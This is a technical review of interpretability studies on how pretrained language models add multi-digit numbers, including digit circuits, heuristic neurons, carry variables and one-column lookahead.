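Small transformers trained on addition compute each column separately and connect the columns through carries. *Modular Arithmetic* argues that pretrained language models also handle the columns separately. Its main evidence comes from digit circuits, which are groups of MLP neurons that each change only one digit of the answer when replaced.

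The study covers Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model got at least 98.5% of the study's addition problems right. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, while the other three write each answer in the study as a single token.

### Picking out the neurons for one column

The researchers gave each model 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries. They then measured how well each neuron's activation distinguished the digit pairs in one column. For example, 347 + 231, 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 all have the units pair 7 and 1. A neuron that processes the units should respond similarly to these three sums and differently to sums with other units pairs.

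The Fisher score turns this idea into a number:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² ÷ Σ n_c σ_c²

Here c is a digit pair, n_c is the number of sums that contain it, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation on those sums, and μ is its mean activation over all sums. The score is the variation between digit pairs divided by the variation within them. Suppose there were only two equally common pairs, with mean activations of 1 and 3 and a variance of 1 within each. Both means are 1 away from the overall mean of 2, so the score would be 1²/1 = 1.

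The digit pair accounts for a fraction F/(1 + F) of the variation in a neuron with score F, which is a third for a score of 0.5 and half for a score of 1. Sums without carries allow 55 pairs of units digits, so with 1,000 sums, a neuron unaffected by the units digits would score about 0.06 by chance.

A candidate circuit consists of all the neurons above some threshold. The researchers tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and reported the one that worked best for each circuit, so their success rates are somewhat inflated.

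### Replacing one digit of an answer

The next step was an interchange intervention. In one example, the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773. When the source's activations replace the base's in the units circuit, the model answers 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773.

In Llama 3 8B, they made the replacement at the last token in layers 15 to 24. The attention heads bring the operands to that token at layers 15 and 16, so earlier MLP layers contribute little at that position. The main test used 200 pairs of sums, with each pair sharing the first operand and differing in every digit of the second. Again, no column produced a carry. An intervention succeeded if the model switched from the base answer to exactly the intended mixture.

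| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The rates were similar when the first operand varied instead of the second. In subtraction, they ranged from 7.5% for the tens digit in Llama 3 70B to 64% for the units digit in OLMo.

General damage to the network is unlikely to explain these successes. Replacing the hundreds circuit in Llama 3 8B raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 46%, while no other mixture of the two answers' digits gained more than about 5 percentage points. The three circuits also serve as controls for one another, because replacing each one mostly changes its own digit.

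But many interventions failed, in ways that varied by model. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the units circuit cut the probability of the base answer by 79 points. Of these, 31 went to the intended answer, 18 to other mixtures of the two answers (mostly ones in which the tens digit also changed), and 30 to outputs that were not mixtures. In Llama 3 70B, the same intervention cut the base answer's probability by only 37 points, 23 of which went to the intended answer. So when the intervention failed in the larger model, it mostly left the original answer in place, perhaps because other components still supplied the old digit.

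### Why Gemma has no units circuit

In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the hundreds circuit included 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons per layer and lasted to the end of the network. The tens circuit was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank sharply. No neuron passed the threshold for the units digit.

This is probably because Gemma outputs only the 5 of 578 at this point. That requires the hundreds digits and the tens digits, which determine whether there is a carry into the hundreds. The units matter at this point only when the tens sum to 9. None of the test sums involved a carry, but the model still has to compute whether there is one. Replacing the hundreds circuit raised the probability of the source's first digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. The researchers call this result somewhat trivial because the intervention replaced most of the neurons in those layers.

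The small transformers that Baeumel and colleagues trained likewise worked out later digits in advance mainly when the output format or a possible carry required it. The input format mattered too. Among the best training runs, models that wrote whole answers reached 98.9% accuracy if they read single digits, but only 85.3% if they read whole numbers. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for Gemma is indirect, because a pretrained model uses the same tokens for reading and writing.

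### How separate are the circuits?

In Llama 3 8B, the three circuits together include about 60% of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers, which is too many for a small specialized mechanism. Many of these neurons may have little influence on the answer, because a high Fisher score means only that a neuron's activity varies with a digit pair.

The researchers report that the circuits have less than 2% of neurons in common at thresholds of 0.7 and above. This is weaker evidence of separate computation than it seems, because the score itself limits the overlap. In sums without carries, the columns vary independently, so the shares of a neuron's variation that come from different columns cannot add up to more than 100%. At a threshold of 0.7, a neuron would need at least 41% of its variation to come from each of two columns to belong to both circuits. More overlap is possible at the thresholds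 that worked best for Llama 3 8B, which were 0.6 for the units and 0.5 for the tens.

Some neurons in the circuits respond to an operand digit instead of an answer digit. A units-circuit neuron in layer 15 is active when the second operand ends in 2, and a tens-circuit neuron in layer 17 is active when the first operand has a 0 in the tens place. Replacing a circuit may therefore change the model's representation of the operands as well as its result for that column. If so, a successful intervention still shows that later layers process the column separately, but not that the replaced neurons did the addition.

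The most important limitation for studying carrying is the choice of sums. Only about a third of sums of two three-digit numbers that total less than 1,000 involve no carrying. In those sums, each answer digit depends on only one column, so even a model that normally lets columns interact could appear to compute each digit separately.

### A bag of simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with operands up to 300. They concluded that the models combine many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than following one general procedure or memorizing whole sums.

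They first tested which parts of Llama 3 8B matter for arithmetic. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Only a few heads mattered much. One copies the first operand to the last token, another copies the operator, and a third the second operand. The MLP layers from 16 onwards then build the answer at that token.

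To check this circuit, they kept its components and replaced all other activations with their averages. They compared the right answer's score with the highest score of any answer, then rescaled the result so that 0 means no circuit and 1 means the whole model. This measure, called faithfulness, was 0.96 on average and 0.97 for addition, where the circuit needed only six attention heads. Faithfulness is a proxy for accuracy. A right answer that scores slightly below the highest still counts for almost 1, so 0.97 does not mean that the circuit gets 97% of sums right.

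Nikankin and colleagues then ranked individual neurons by their effect. Keeping the top 200 in each of the later MLP layers, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. They plotted each of these neurons' activity against the two operands and looked for patterns:

- Range rules apply when an operand or the result lies in some interval, such as results from 150 to 180.
- Remainder rules apply when a number leaves a certain remainder, such as operands that leave 2 when divided by 5.
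- Digit-pattern rules apply when certain digits appear in certain places, such as a 5 in the tens.
- Some neurons respond when both operands are the same.

In division, some neurons follow another type of rule, favouring a few unrelated results. An automated test matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule.

The test compared the sums that a rule covers with an equal number of sums on which the neuron was most active, or contributed most to the right answer. It counted a match if the two sets shared at least 60% of their sums. This threshold is strict for a narrow rule but lenient for a rule such as "the first operand is even", which covers half of all sums. A neuron unrelated to that rule would reach about 50% by chance. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence of how exactly each neuron follows its rule.

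The knockout experiments are stronger evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In another test, they used the rules to pick the neurons that should matter for a particular problem. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

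These results suggest that each answer gets support from several rules. For 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron might boost results from 150 to 180 and another might boost even numbers. Neither is enough to determine 158, but their contributions add up. Problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

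### Are the rules fragments of digit circuits?

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that the two accounts describe the same neurons. Whether a result is even depends only on its last digit, so a neuron that responds to even results could be part of the units circuit. A neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 is equivalent to a detector for a 9 in the hundreds place.

The researchers examined the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each column in each of layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B. As they expected, a neuron in layer 19 that responds to even results belongs to the units circuit, and a neuron in layer 23 that responds to results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds circuit. They describe this as a small qualitative analysis. Because they looked only at neurons with the highest scores for a single column, they were likely to find neurons that follow single-column rules.

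Several of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe in the same model do not fit so neatly:

| What the neuron favours | Layer | Answer digits it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Even results | 19 | Units |
| Results from 900 to 999 | 23 | Hundreds |
| Results from 150 to 180, in subtraction | 24 | Hundreds and tens |
| Results from 250 to 259 | 31 | Hundreds and tens |
| Results ending in 64 | 31 | Tens and units |
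| Results divisible by 8, in subtraction | 29 | All three |

The first two rows are the examples from *Modular Arithmetic*. Of the other four neurons, three are in layers 29 to 31, after the layers where the digit circuits were replaced. Llama has to produce the whole answer as one token, so it may work on the columns separately at first and combine them near the end. The neuron in layer 24 suggests that some mixing starts earlier. The proposal also covers only some remainders, since the last digit does not determine the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 8.

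The accounts also differ in how many neurons they involve. The digit circuits include 60% of the neurons in a layer and the rules 1.5%, while the 28 neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* make up about 0.2% of layer 18 in Llama 3.1 8B. Much of this difference comes from the methods. The Fisher score selects neurons that carry information about a digit, whereas Nikankin and colleagues selected neurons that affect the answer. It also takes more neurons to change an answer than to produce one, because the unchanged neurons still support the old digit. The group of 28 is probably incomplete. When they were the only neurons left in that layer's MLP, most of the errors were on larger numbers, which suggests that some neurons with longer periods were missing.

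Llama seems to have many neurons that follow simple rules, with enough of them depending mainly on one column that researchers can change a single digit of the answer. The computation is more organized than an arbitrary collection of rules, but it isn't three independent calculations.

### A rough size and an exact last digit

Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to divide the work differently. Anthropic researchers traced how it adds 36 + 59. They studied features, which are learned units that approximate what the MLP layers do and are meant to be easier to interpret than single neurons.

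When the model adds 36 and 59, its features can be grouped into parallel paths. One path finds the exact last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of endings, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Another path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate one for sums near 92. A third path has intermediate precision. The paths combine near the end of the network to give 95.

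The features for pairs of endings work like entries in a memorized addition table, and a model might need them for a mathematical reason. Suppose a unit adds one input from each operand, is active when the total is above zero, and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four inputs appear in 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so those two totals cannot both be zero or less, and the unit must also be active for at least one sum that does not make 5. To detect all the sums that make 5 and no others, a model needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular combinations of digits.

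Interventions supported the division into a rough-size path and a last-digit path. When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9, and the rough-size features stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 expected if both numbers ended in 6. The features only approximate the model, so the trace misses some of its calculation.

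Learned features may not be necessary for this kind of work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared features and neurons on a task where Llama 3.1 8B had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. About 200 neurons almost completely explained the model's choices, and an explanation using features needed a similar number. This makes it more plausible that the accounts of Claude and Llama differ because of the models themselves, and not just because of the choice between features and neurons, although a grammar task can't confirm that.

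When asked how it got 95, Claude said that it had added the units, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace contains no such carrying step, and the two paths can produce the answer without one. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to the estimate of 92. Choosing 95 over 85 accounts for the carry, because 85 is the sum without the carried 1. Addition by rotation works on the same principle, but uses a long wave in place of the estimate.

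This works only if the estimate partly depends on the units digits. The tens digits alone, 3 and 5, place the sum between 80 and 98. The middle of that range is 89, and the closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is wrong. Over all pairs of units digits, this method would get the carry right only 75% of the time. If the model instead estimates each operand to within 2, its estimate of the sum is off by at most 4, so the closest number with the correct last digit is always the right answer.

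The estimate has to be relatively more precise as the numbers get longer. For 147 + 255 = 402, it must be within 5 of the true sum, or about 1%, to rule out 392 and 412. For a sum around a million, it must still be within 5, or about five parts in a million. Combining a rough estimate with the last digit is therefore a good method for two-digit sums, but for long ones a model also needs more information about the columns in between.

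Llama's digit circuits and Claude's two paths predict different answers for some digit replacements. Suppose the base answer is 578 and the new units digit is 2. If the model computes each digit separately, it should answer 572. If it picks the number ending in 2 closest to an unchanged estimate of 578, it should answer 582. For a new digit of 3, as in the example of 573, the second method gives a tie between 573 and 583. The two methods predict the same answer whenever the old and new digits differ by less than 5, so a count of successful replacements does little to distinguish them. Interventions that introduce a carry are more informative because they directly compare answers such as 572 and 582.

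## Where does a pretrained language model hold the carry?

Llama models add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, including sums with carries. They would get every sum with a carry wrong if they computed the units, tens and hundreds independently, so information must pass between the columns somewhere. Several groups have tried to find where this happens by inserting a carry into a sum that has none, or removing one. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

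### Digit circuits from a sum that carries

The digit circuits in *Modular Arithmetic* are groups of neurons whose activity varies with the digits in one column. In a follow-up experiment on Llama 3 8B, the researchers replaced a circuit's activations with those from a sum that carries, using 200 pairs of sums for each circuit:

| Circuit replaced | Base | Source | Answer if only the digit changes | Answer if the carry comes too |
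|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 347 + 231 = 578 | 347 + 415 = 762 | 572 | 582 |
| Tens | 347 + 231 = 578 | 347 + 482 = 829 | 528 | 628 |

In both cases, the answer without the carry gained the most probability, and the answer with the carry gained much less. The units neurons therefore influence the units digit but mostly don't raise the tens digit. The researchers conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

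The preference for answers like 572 also counts against the idea that Llama combines a rough size with an exact last digit. That method would give 582 here, though for some other pairs of sums it gives the same answer as separate digit circuits would.

The experiment gives less evidence about where the model holds the carry. The researchers picked the circuits using only sums without carries. A neuron that becomes active only when a column reaches 10 would have been nearly inactive on all of those sums, so the selection could easily have missed it. The swap also left the rest of the residual stream unchanged, including the operand digits that attention heads had already brought to the last token. A carry detector outside the circuit would still have received the base prompt's 7 and 1, which don't produce a carry. So the units circuit is probably not the main route for the carry, but other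 neurons in the same layers could be.

### Why Gemma seems to give the opposite result

Baeumel and colleagues made the second swap in the table on Gemma 2 9B, and there the carry did transfer. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by about 50 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by almost as much. For 578, the shift is from 5 to 6.

The difference may come from tokenization, which would give the "tens circuit" a different function in each model. Llama writes 578 as one token, so at the equals sign it needs the answer's tens digit, and most of the neurons that vary with the operands' tens digits there could be helping to produce the 7. Gemma writes only the 5 at that point. The operands' tens digits affect the 5 only through their carry, so neurons that vary with those digits and affect the output should mainly be transmitting that carry.

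*Modular Arithmetic* reports that in Gemma, information about the operands reaches the last token at layer 28. The tens circuit shrinks only a few layers later, as we would expect if the model used the tens digits briefly to find the carry. The paper suggests this role for the circuit, but only as a possibility.

Tokenization is only one of many differences between Llama and Gemma, so a better test would compare two steps within the same model. When Gemma writes the 7 after the 5, replacing the tens circuit should change the digit. Llama could provide the reverse case. To add 111382 and 111634, it first writes 223, and at that step the groups 382 and 634 affect the output only through their carry. If the tokenization account is right, neurons that respond to the hundreds digits of those groups should transmit a carry in Llama too.

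### Attention heads

The swaps in Llama and Gemma replaced MLP neurons, but attention heads must also be involved, since they bring together digits from different columns. Kruthoff's 2024 study of small transformers also looked at three language models with seven billion parameters each. In the small models, attention in the second layer determines where a carry is needed, and the last MLP adds it. Kruthoff calls the evidence that attention and MLPs split the work this way in the larger models suggestive, and it is much weaker than the ablation evidence from the small models.

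### The search for a single carry variable

Carry information is fairly easy to find in Llama. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan trained linear probes on Llama 3 8B Instruct and found a regular order across its layers. The early layers represent the layout of the sum, the middle layers contain the column sums and carries, and the answer digits become readable after that. The next step is to find a part of the internal state that holds the carry and change it.

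A 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, MIB, set this as a task for Llama 3.1 8B. It proposes that the model adds the units, adds the tens, and keeps a separate yes-or-no variable for whether the units carry. A swap of that variable alone makes a definite prediction:

- The base is 27 + 64 = 91, where the units carry.
- The source is 18 + 11 = 29, where they don't.
- With the source's carry variable in place, the base should give 81.

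Researchers don't know in advance which part of the residual stream holds such a variable, so they train a map to find it. The map expresses the model's internal state in new coordinates, one of which is meant to represent the carry. They then replace that coordinate in the base with its value in the source, convert the result back and let the model continue. Training adjusts the map so that the model gives the predicted answers as often as possible. The usual map is a rotation, which turns the axes without stretching them, but rotations failed on this task.

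Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tried an only slightly more flexible map, which rotates the whole state and then stretches it within a plane of two coordinates, one of which is swapped. They trained it on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others. It worked well in many layers, and best at layer 20. They went on to show that this apparent discovery of the missing carry variable was probably an artefact of the method.

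### How a false carry variable passes the test

Any swap of one coordinate under a linear map has this form:

new state = base state + [r · (source state − base state)] w

Here the map reads the difference between the two sums along the direction r and writes the change along the direction w. The dot is the scalar product, which measures how far the difference extends along r. If the map is a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, but they can differ if the map can stretch the state.

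Suppose the residual stream has a direction D that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, but that the model doesn't use for adding. Suppose it also has an unrelated direction S, at right angles to D, along which a push of 10 units changes the answer by ten. Take 27 + 64 to be at +1 on D and 18 + 11 at −1. With r = D and w = D + 5S, the swap works like this:

1. The difference between source and base along D is −1 − 1 = −2.
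2. The swap adds −2 times w to the base, which is −2 units along D and −10 units along S.
3. The push along S lowers the answer from 91 to 81.

If the source were 38 + 45 = 83, which also carries, it would be at +1 like the base, so the difference would be 0 and the answer would correctly stay at 91. The map therefore makes all the right predictions, although the model never uses D to decide whether to add ten and the map itself supplies that connection. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

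Real sums with a carry would not all be at exactly +1. In this example, a spread of 0.1 would produce an unwanted push of up to 0.5 along S, which is harmless if the answer changes only after a much larger push. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map always exists if the two groups are well enough separated and the spread within each is small enough. Using rotations is safer because a rotation can't amplify the difference between the groups, but it can still produce the same illusion if they are much further apart.

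### Evidence that the carry variable was false

To see what their map had captured at layer 20, Sutter and colleagues moved sums to points across its two-dimensional plane and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal, while the answer rose or fell by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. Both groups were in a region where the answer didn't change, so moving a sum from the position of a typical carrying sum to that of a typical non-carrying one had no effect. With a real carry variable, that move should have changed the answer by ten.

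The same test gave a different result for a feature that a model does use. In Pythia 1B, a map was trained to find whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, which determines the form of the verb. Singular subjects were in the region where the model is more likely to produce singular verbs, and plural subjects were in the region for plural verbs.

They also trained maps to link the carry to shifts that make no sense arithmetically. With a shift of 3, for example, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 88. They tried every shift from 1 to 9, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, so the method would probably have succeeded with a carry worth 10 even if the model had no such variable. That success is therefore only weak evidence that the model has one.

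Finally, they removed both directions from the residual stream at layer 20. Llama then got 98.8% of the sums right, down from 99.1%. Removing random pairs of directions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points across ten trials, so the two directions may matter very slightly. But if the model had lost the carry, accuracy should have fallen much further. The units carry in 45% of random two-digit sums, so a model that ignored carries would get only about 55% right.

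Sutter and colleagues point out that when researchers remove one component of a model, other components may compensate. A small drop in accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the directions are unnecessary, but the model may still use them when they are present. The layer also matters because Llama may already have added the carry to the tens digit by layer 20, in which case a direction that separates carrying sums could be left over from an earlier step. Removing it would then have little effect on accuracy, even if the model had used it a few layers before.

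These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. Sutter and colleagues note that it could exist in a form that linear maps can't isolate. Their criticism applies less to the swap in Gemma, because Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of a group of neurons from one real sum to another. They didn't train a map to produce the answer they wanted, so the method couldn't connect two unrelated directions.

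### Reading the carry without controlling it

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model that can write out its working before it answers. After pretraining, its developers trained it first on example responses, then on preferences between responses, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Dalton compared the model after the first of these stages with the finished one.

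The problems were additions of two-, four- or six-digit numbers, with the working shown. For each column and layer, Dalton trained one linear probe to read the carry coming in and another to read the carry going out. The table shows their accuracy on new problems, averaged over the 32 layers. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value.

| Carry | Where the probe reads it | Baseline | After first stage | Finished model |
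|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming | End of the prompt | 57% | 71% | 74% |
| Incoming | Two-thirds through the working | 57% | 57% | 61% |
| Incoming | Answer digits | 57% | 67% | 63% |
| Outgoing | End of the prompt | 55% | 72% | 73% |
| Outgoing | Two-thirds through the working | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Outgoing | Answer digits | 55% | 75% | 72% |

The probes clearly beat the baseline at the end of the prompt and in the answer, but they could do this without reading a carry. A probe that could read only one of the two digits in the column that produces the carry could still predict that a column with a 9 carries and one with a 0 doesn't. In random sums, such predictions are right 75% of the time, and no figure in the table is higher. Dalton's problems were not purely random, so the comparison is rough, but the probes may be reading operand digits rather than a carry that the model has computed.

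The small training sets may also have made the probes less accurate. Each set had at most 192 problems, far fewer than the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. The probes for the answer digits did worse than the baseline, although other researchers who trained probes on more examples have read answer digits well in other models.

Dalton then tested whether the direction found by the incoming-carry probe controls the answer. The test used 73 problems that both versions of the model got right and in which a different incoming carry would change exactly one answer digit. For each problem, Dalton moved the activation along the probe's direction to the average position of problems with the opposite carry. These edits were made in layer 16 or 24, either at the end of the prompt, two-thirds of the way through the working, or at the end of the working. As a control, Dalton made equally large changes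 in three random directions.

If the direction controlled the carry, the model should have shifted towards the answer with the changed digit. Relative to the controls, the log-odds of that answer changed by 0.004 in the first-stage model and by −0.002 in the finished one. The larger change is only a 0.4% rise in the odds, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

### Larger interventions in the same model

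A carry could be spread over many directions, so Dalton also trained rotations that swap a larger part of the internal state. The four-digit sums in each pair differed in the carry into the tens or hundreds column, and a swap counted as a success only if the model gave the exact answer that the new carry would produce. The best rotations swapped about half of the residual stream at layer 7. They succeeded on 1 of 64 new pairs in the first-stage model and 8 of 64 in the finished one.

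This failure is only moderate evidence against a carry variable. Dalton had 1,024 training pairs, while Sutter and colleagues had more than thirty times as many for a simpler task. The swap in the first-stage model was also far from precise, because the other answer digits stayed the same in only 62.5% of cases.

In another test, Dalton copied the entire layer 27 residual stream at eight tokens just before the calculation of the chosen column. This never produced the complete expected answer in 64 new problems. On 15 pairs with naturally written working, similar copying made the expected digit slightly more likely but had little effect on the complete answer.

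Such tests are harder to interpret when the model writes out its working, because it can attend to the operands and the steps it has already written. An edit to a few tokens leaves all of this text in place. The carry may even be written out, in a phrase such as "carry the 1", and the model can read it from there.

Dalton found some support for this by blocking the model's attention to parts of its working. Blocking only the step that used a carry did little more damage than blocking a random step. But when Dalton also blocked the step before it, which had usually computed the carry, the finished model changed the relevant digit more often than it did with two random steps blocked. The model can apparently recover a carry from nearby text when one mention is missing. Blocking both steps also disturbed other digits, so the damage can't come only from the missing carry.

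Written working can control a model's answer. Dalton gave both versions of the model ten problems they could solve without any working, along with working that ended in a wrong answer. The first-stage model repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems, and the finished model on seven. A model that shows its working may therefore have less need to hold a carry internally than one that must answer immediately, so the two cases need separate tests.

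### What a convincing test would need

The sums used to select components should include some with carries and some without, since neurons that respond only to a carry would otherwise go unnoticed. Replacing the selected components' activations in 27 + 64 with those from another sum should then change the answer to 81 if the other sum doesn't carry and leave it at 91 if it does, whatever that sum's digits are.

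Correct answers would still not be enough, because removing the carry into the tens column changes the answer just as subtracting ten does, so final answers cannot distinguish the two. The same training method should therefore fail when researchers use it to link the carry to a shift of 3 or 7. Moving a sum from the usual position of sums that carry to that of sums that don't should also change the answer without amplification.

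If the proposed carry signal is removed, the model should answer 81 instead of 91 to 27 + 64 but still get 18 + 11, which has no carry, right. If its answers don't change, the researchers would need to remove several candidates together, as Quirke and colleagues did with the redundant borrow heads in their small models.

Sums with a carry cascade would provide a further check. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units carry into a tens column whose digits sum to 9. An intervention that removed this carry should change the answer to 392, because the tens would no longer carry either. An intervention that changed only the tens digit would give 492. Dalton's tests could not distinguish the two because they used problems in which the carry out of the chosen column stayed the same.

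## How many columns ahead does a language model look when it writes the first digit?

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that when a pretrained language model writes one digit of a sum, it estimates the incoming carry from the next column alone, and guesses if that column leaves two possible carries. Baeumel and colleagues tested this hypothesis in Gemma 2 9B by swapping in a carry through neurons that respond to the tens digits.

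### Estimating a carry from one column

The rule takes the column sum to the right of the digit being written and works out the carry twice, once with nothing coming into that column and once with the largest carry that could come in. If both give the same result, the carry is settled. If they differ, the rule picks one of the two at random. Baeumel and colleagues illustrate it with these sums:

| Sum | Tens column sum | With the largest carry in | Carry into the hundreds | First digit |
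|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 = 440 | 13 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 3 or 4 |
| 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901 | 28 | 31 | 2 or 3 | 8 or 9 |

The doubtful column sums are 9 for two operands and any number ending in 7, 8 or 9 for four.

### What probes read before the first digit

Baeumel and colleagues got the idea from linear probes, which they trained on 4,500 two-operand sums and tested on 500 more. The probes took as input the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the hundreds digit. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the probes predicted the answer's hundreds digit accurately and its tens digit fairly well, but they got the units digit right less than 24% of the time at every layer. Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not use the units at this point.

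The low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model doesn't need the answer's units digit to write the first digit. Writing the 4 of 402 requires the carry from the units, but not the 2. Suppose the model's activations encoded whether the units carry and nothing else about them. A probe for the units digit could then do no better than to answer 0 when the units carry and 9 when they don't. It would be right when the units digits sum to 10 (9% of random pairs) or to 9 (10%), for a total of 19%. A score below 24% is therefore compatible with activations that encode the units carry perfectly.

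A better test would be to train a probe to read the units carry itself on sums whose tens digits add up to 9. Yan trained carry probes on Llama 3 8B that were almost 100% accurate for the units, tens and hundreds from layer 19 onward. But Llama has to produce all three digits at once, so this result doesn't show what Mistral or Gemma computes before writing the first digit.

### Five kinds of carry

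The behavioural evidence is stronger. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries, and measured how often the whole answer was right:

| Example | Tens column sum | Is one column enough? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 8 or less, no carry anywhere | Yes | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
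| 236 + 125 = 361 | 8 or less, units carry | Yes | 100% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9, units carry | No | 77% | 94% | 68% | 100% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 10 or more | Yes | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9, units don't carry | No | 71% | 80% | 74% | 100% |

The three models that write one digit at a time do worst on the two sets where the tens digits sum to 9. In those sets, every wrong answer from Mistral and Gemma 2 9B had a wrong first digit. Carrying itself is not the problem, since the models are nearly always right on sums with a carry from the tens, and the fifth set is hard even though it involves no carries.

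These results also show that the models use some information about the units when they write the first digit. Gemma 2 9B did better than expected on the third set, and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that it tends to add a carry in doubtful cases. Such a bias would lower accuracy on the fifth set by as much as it raised accuracy on the third. A model that used no information about the units and added a carry in 94% of doubtful cases would get 94% of the third set right and 6% of the fifth. Whatever the bias, the two accuracies would add up to about 100%. The actual totals are 174% for Gemma 2 9B, 148% for Mistral and 142% for Gemma 2 2B.

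Each set has 100 sums, so sampling error can't explain gaps this large, and information from the units column must be reaching the first digit. Gemma 2 9B performs as if it worked out the units carry in about 74% of the doubtful sums and guessed in the rest. For Mistral the figure is 48%. The models may instead form a graded estimate of the carry, as *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

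The digits that models write after a wrong first digit don't fit the one-digit lookahead rule either. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that starts with 3 tends to write 391. The rule would give 301, because the units sum to 11 and carry into the tens. For 256 + 142 = 398, a model that starts with 4 tends to write 400, where the rule would give 498. Baeumel and colleagues explain that the model keeps its answer close to the true sum, which implies that it has some estimate of the whole answer's size.

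### How accurate would the rule be?

Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one-digit lookahead would get the first digit of a two-operand sum right 97.4% of the time, and they describe this as an upper bound on what the models can do. They treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 is about twice as common, so one-digit lookahead would be right 95% of the time.

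On 5,000 two-operand sums, Gemma 2 2B got the first digit right 92.2% of the time, Mistral 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B 98.8%. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy is therefore above the bound on either calculation. It also agrees well with the results from the five sets, in which the model got 13% of the doubtful sums wrong on average. If a tenth of all sums are doubtful, that should produce errors in 1.3% of first digits, and the observed rate was 1.2%.

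Mistral's 94.0% is close to the corrected 95% partly by coincidence. Its 26% error rate on the doubtful sets would account for wrong first digits in only 2.6% of sums, less than half of its actual errors.

One-digit lookahead is a strong tendency in these models, not a strict limit, and its strength varies from model to model. Quirke and colleagues think that one of their small models learned to check a single column before it learned to use carries from more distant columns. Pretrained models may have stopped partway through the same process, because a one-column check already handles most of the sums they encounter, but nobody has tested this.

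### More than two operands

The doubtful sums become more common with every extra operand, which is how Baeumel and colleagues explain why models do so badly on longer lists of numbers. Here are their predictions for the first digit, next to two corrected figures for random digits:

| Operands | Doubtful column sums | Published prediction | Prediction for random digits | Best possible guess from one column |
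|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 97.4% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 92.8% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 30% | 87.8% | 85% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | 55.5% | 55% | 92% |

The last column shows a larger problem than the choice of probabilities. The rule flips a fair coin whenever two carries are possible, but with several operands the two are rarely equally likely. In a long sum of four numbers, the carry into a column is 1 or 2 in 22 out of 24 cases, 0 in one case and 3 in one case. If the column's own digits sum to 27, it carries 3 only when it receives a 3, so a model that always assumed a carry of 2 would be right 23 times out of 24. If they sum to 29, always assuming a carry of 3 would be right equally often. Of these three sums, only 28 makes the two carries equally likely.

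A model that used one column and guessed sensibly would therefore lose little accuracy as the number of operands grew. The published prediction falls steeply because it assumes the model guesses at random. Missing information from columns further right would not by itself cause such a steep decline.

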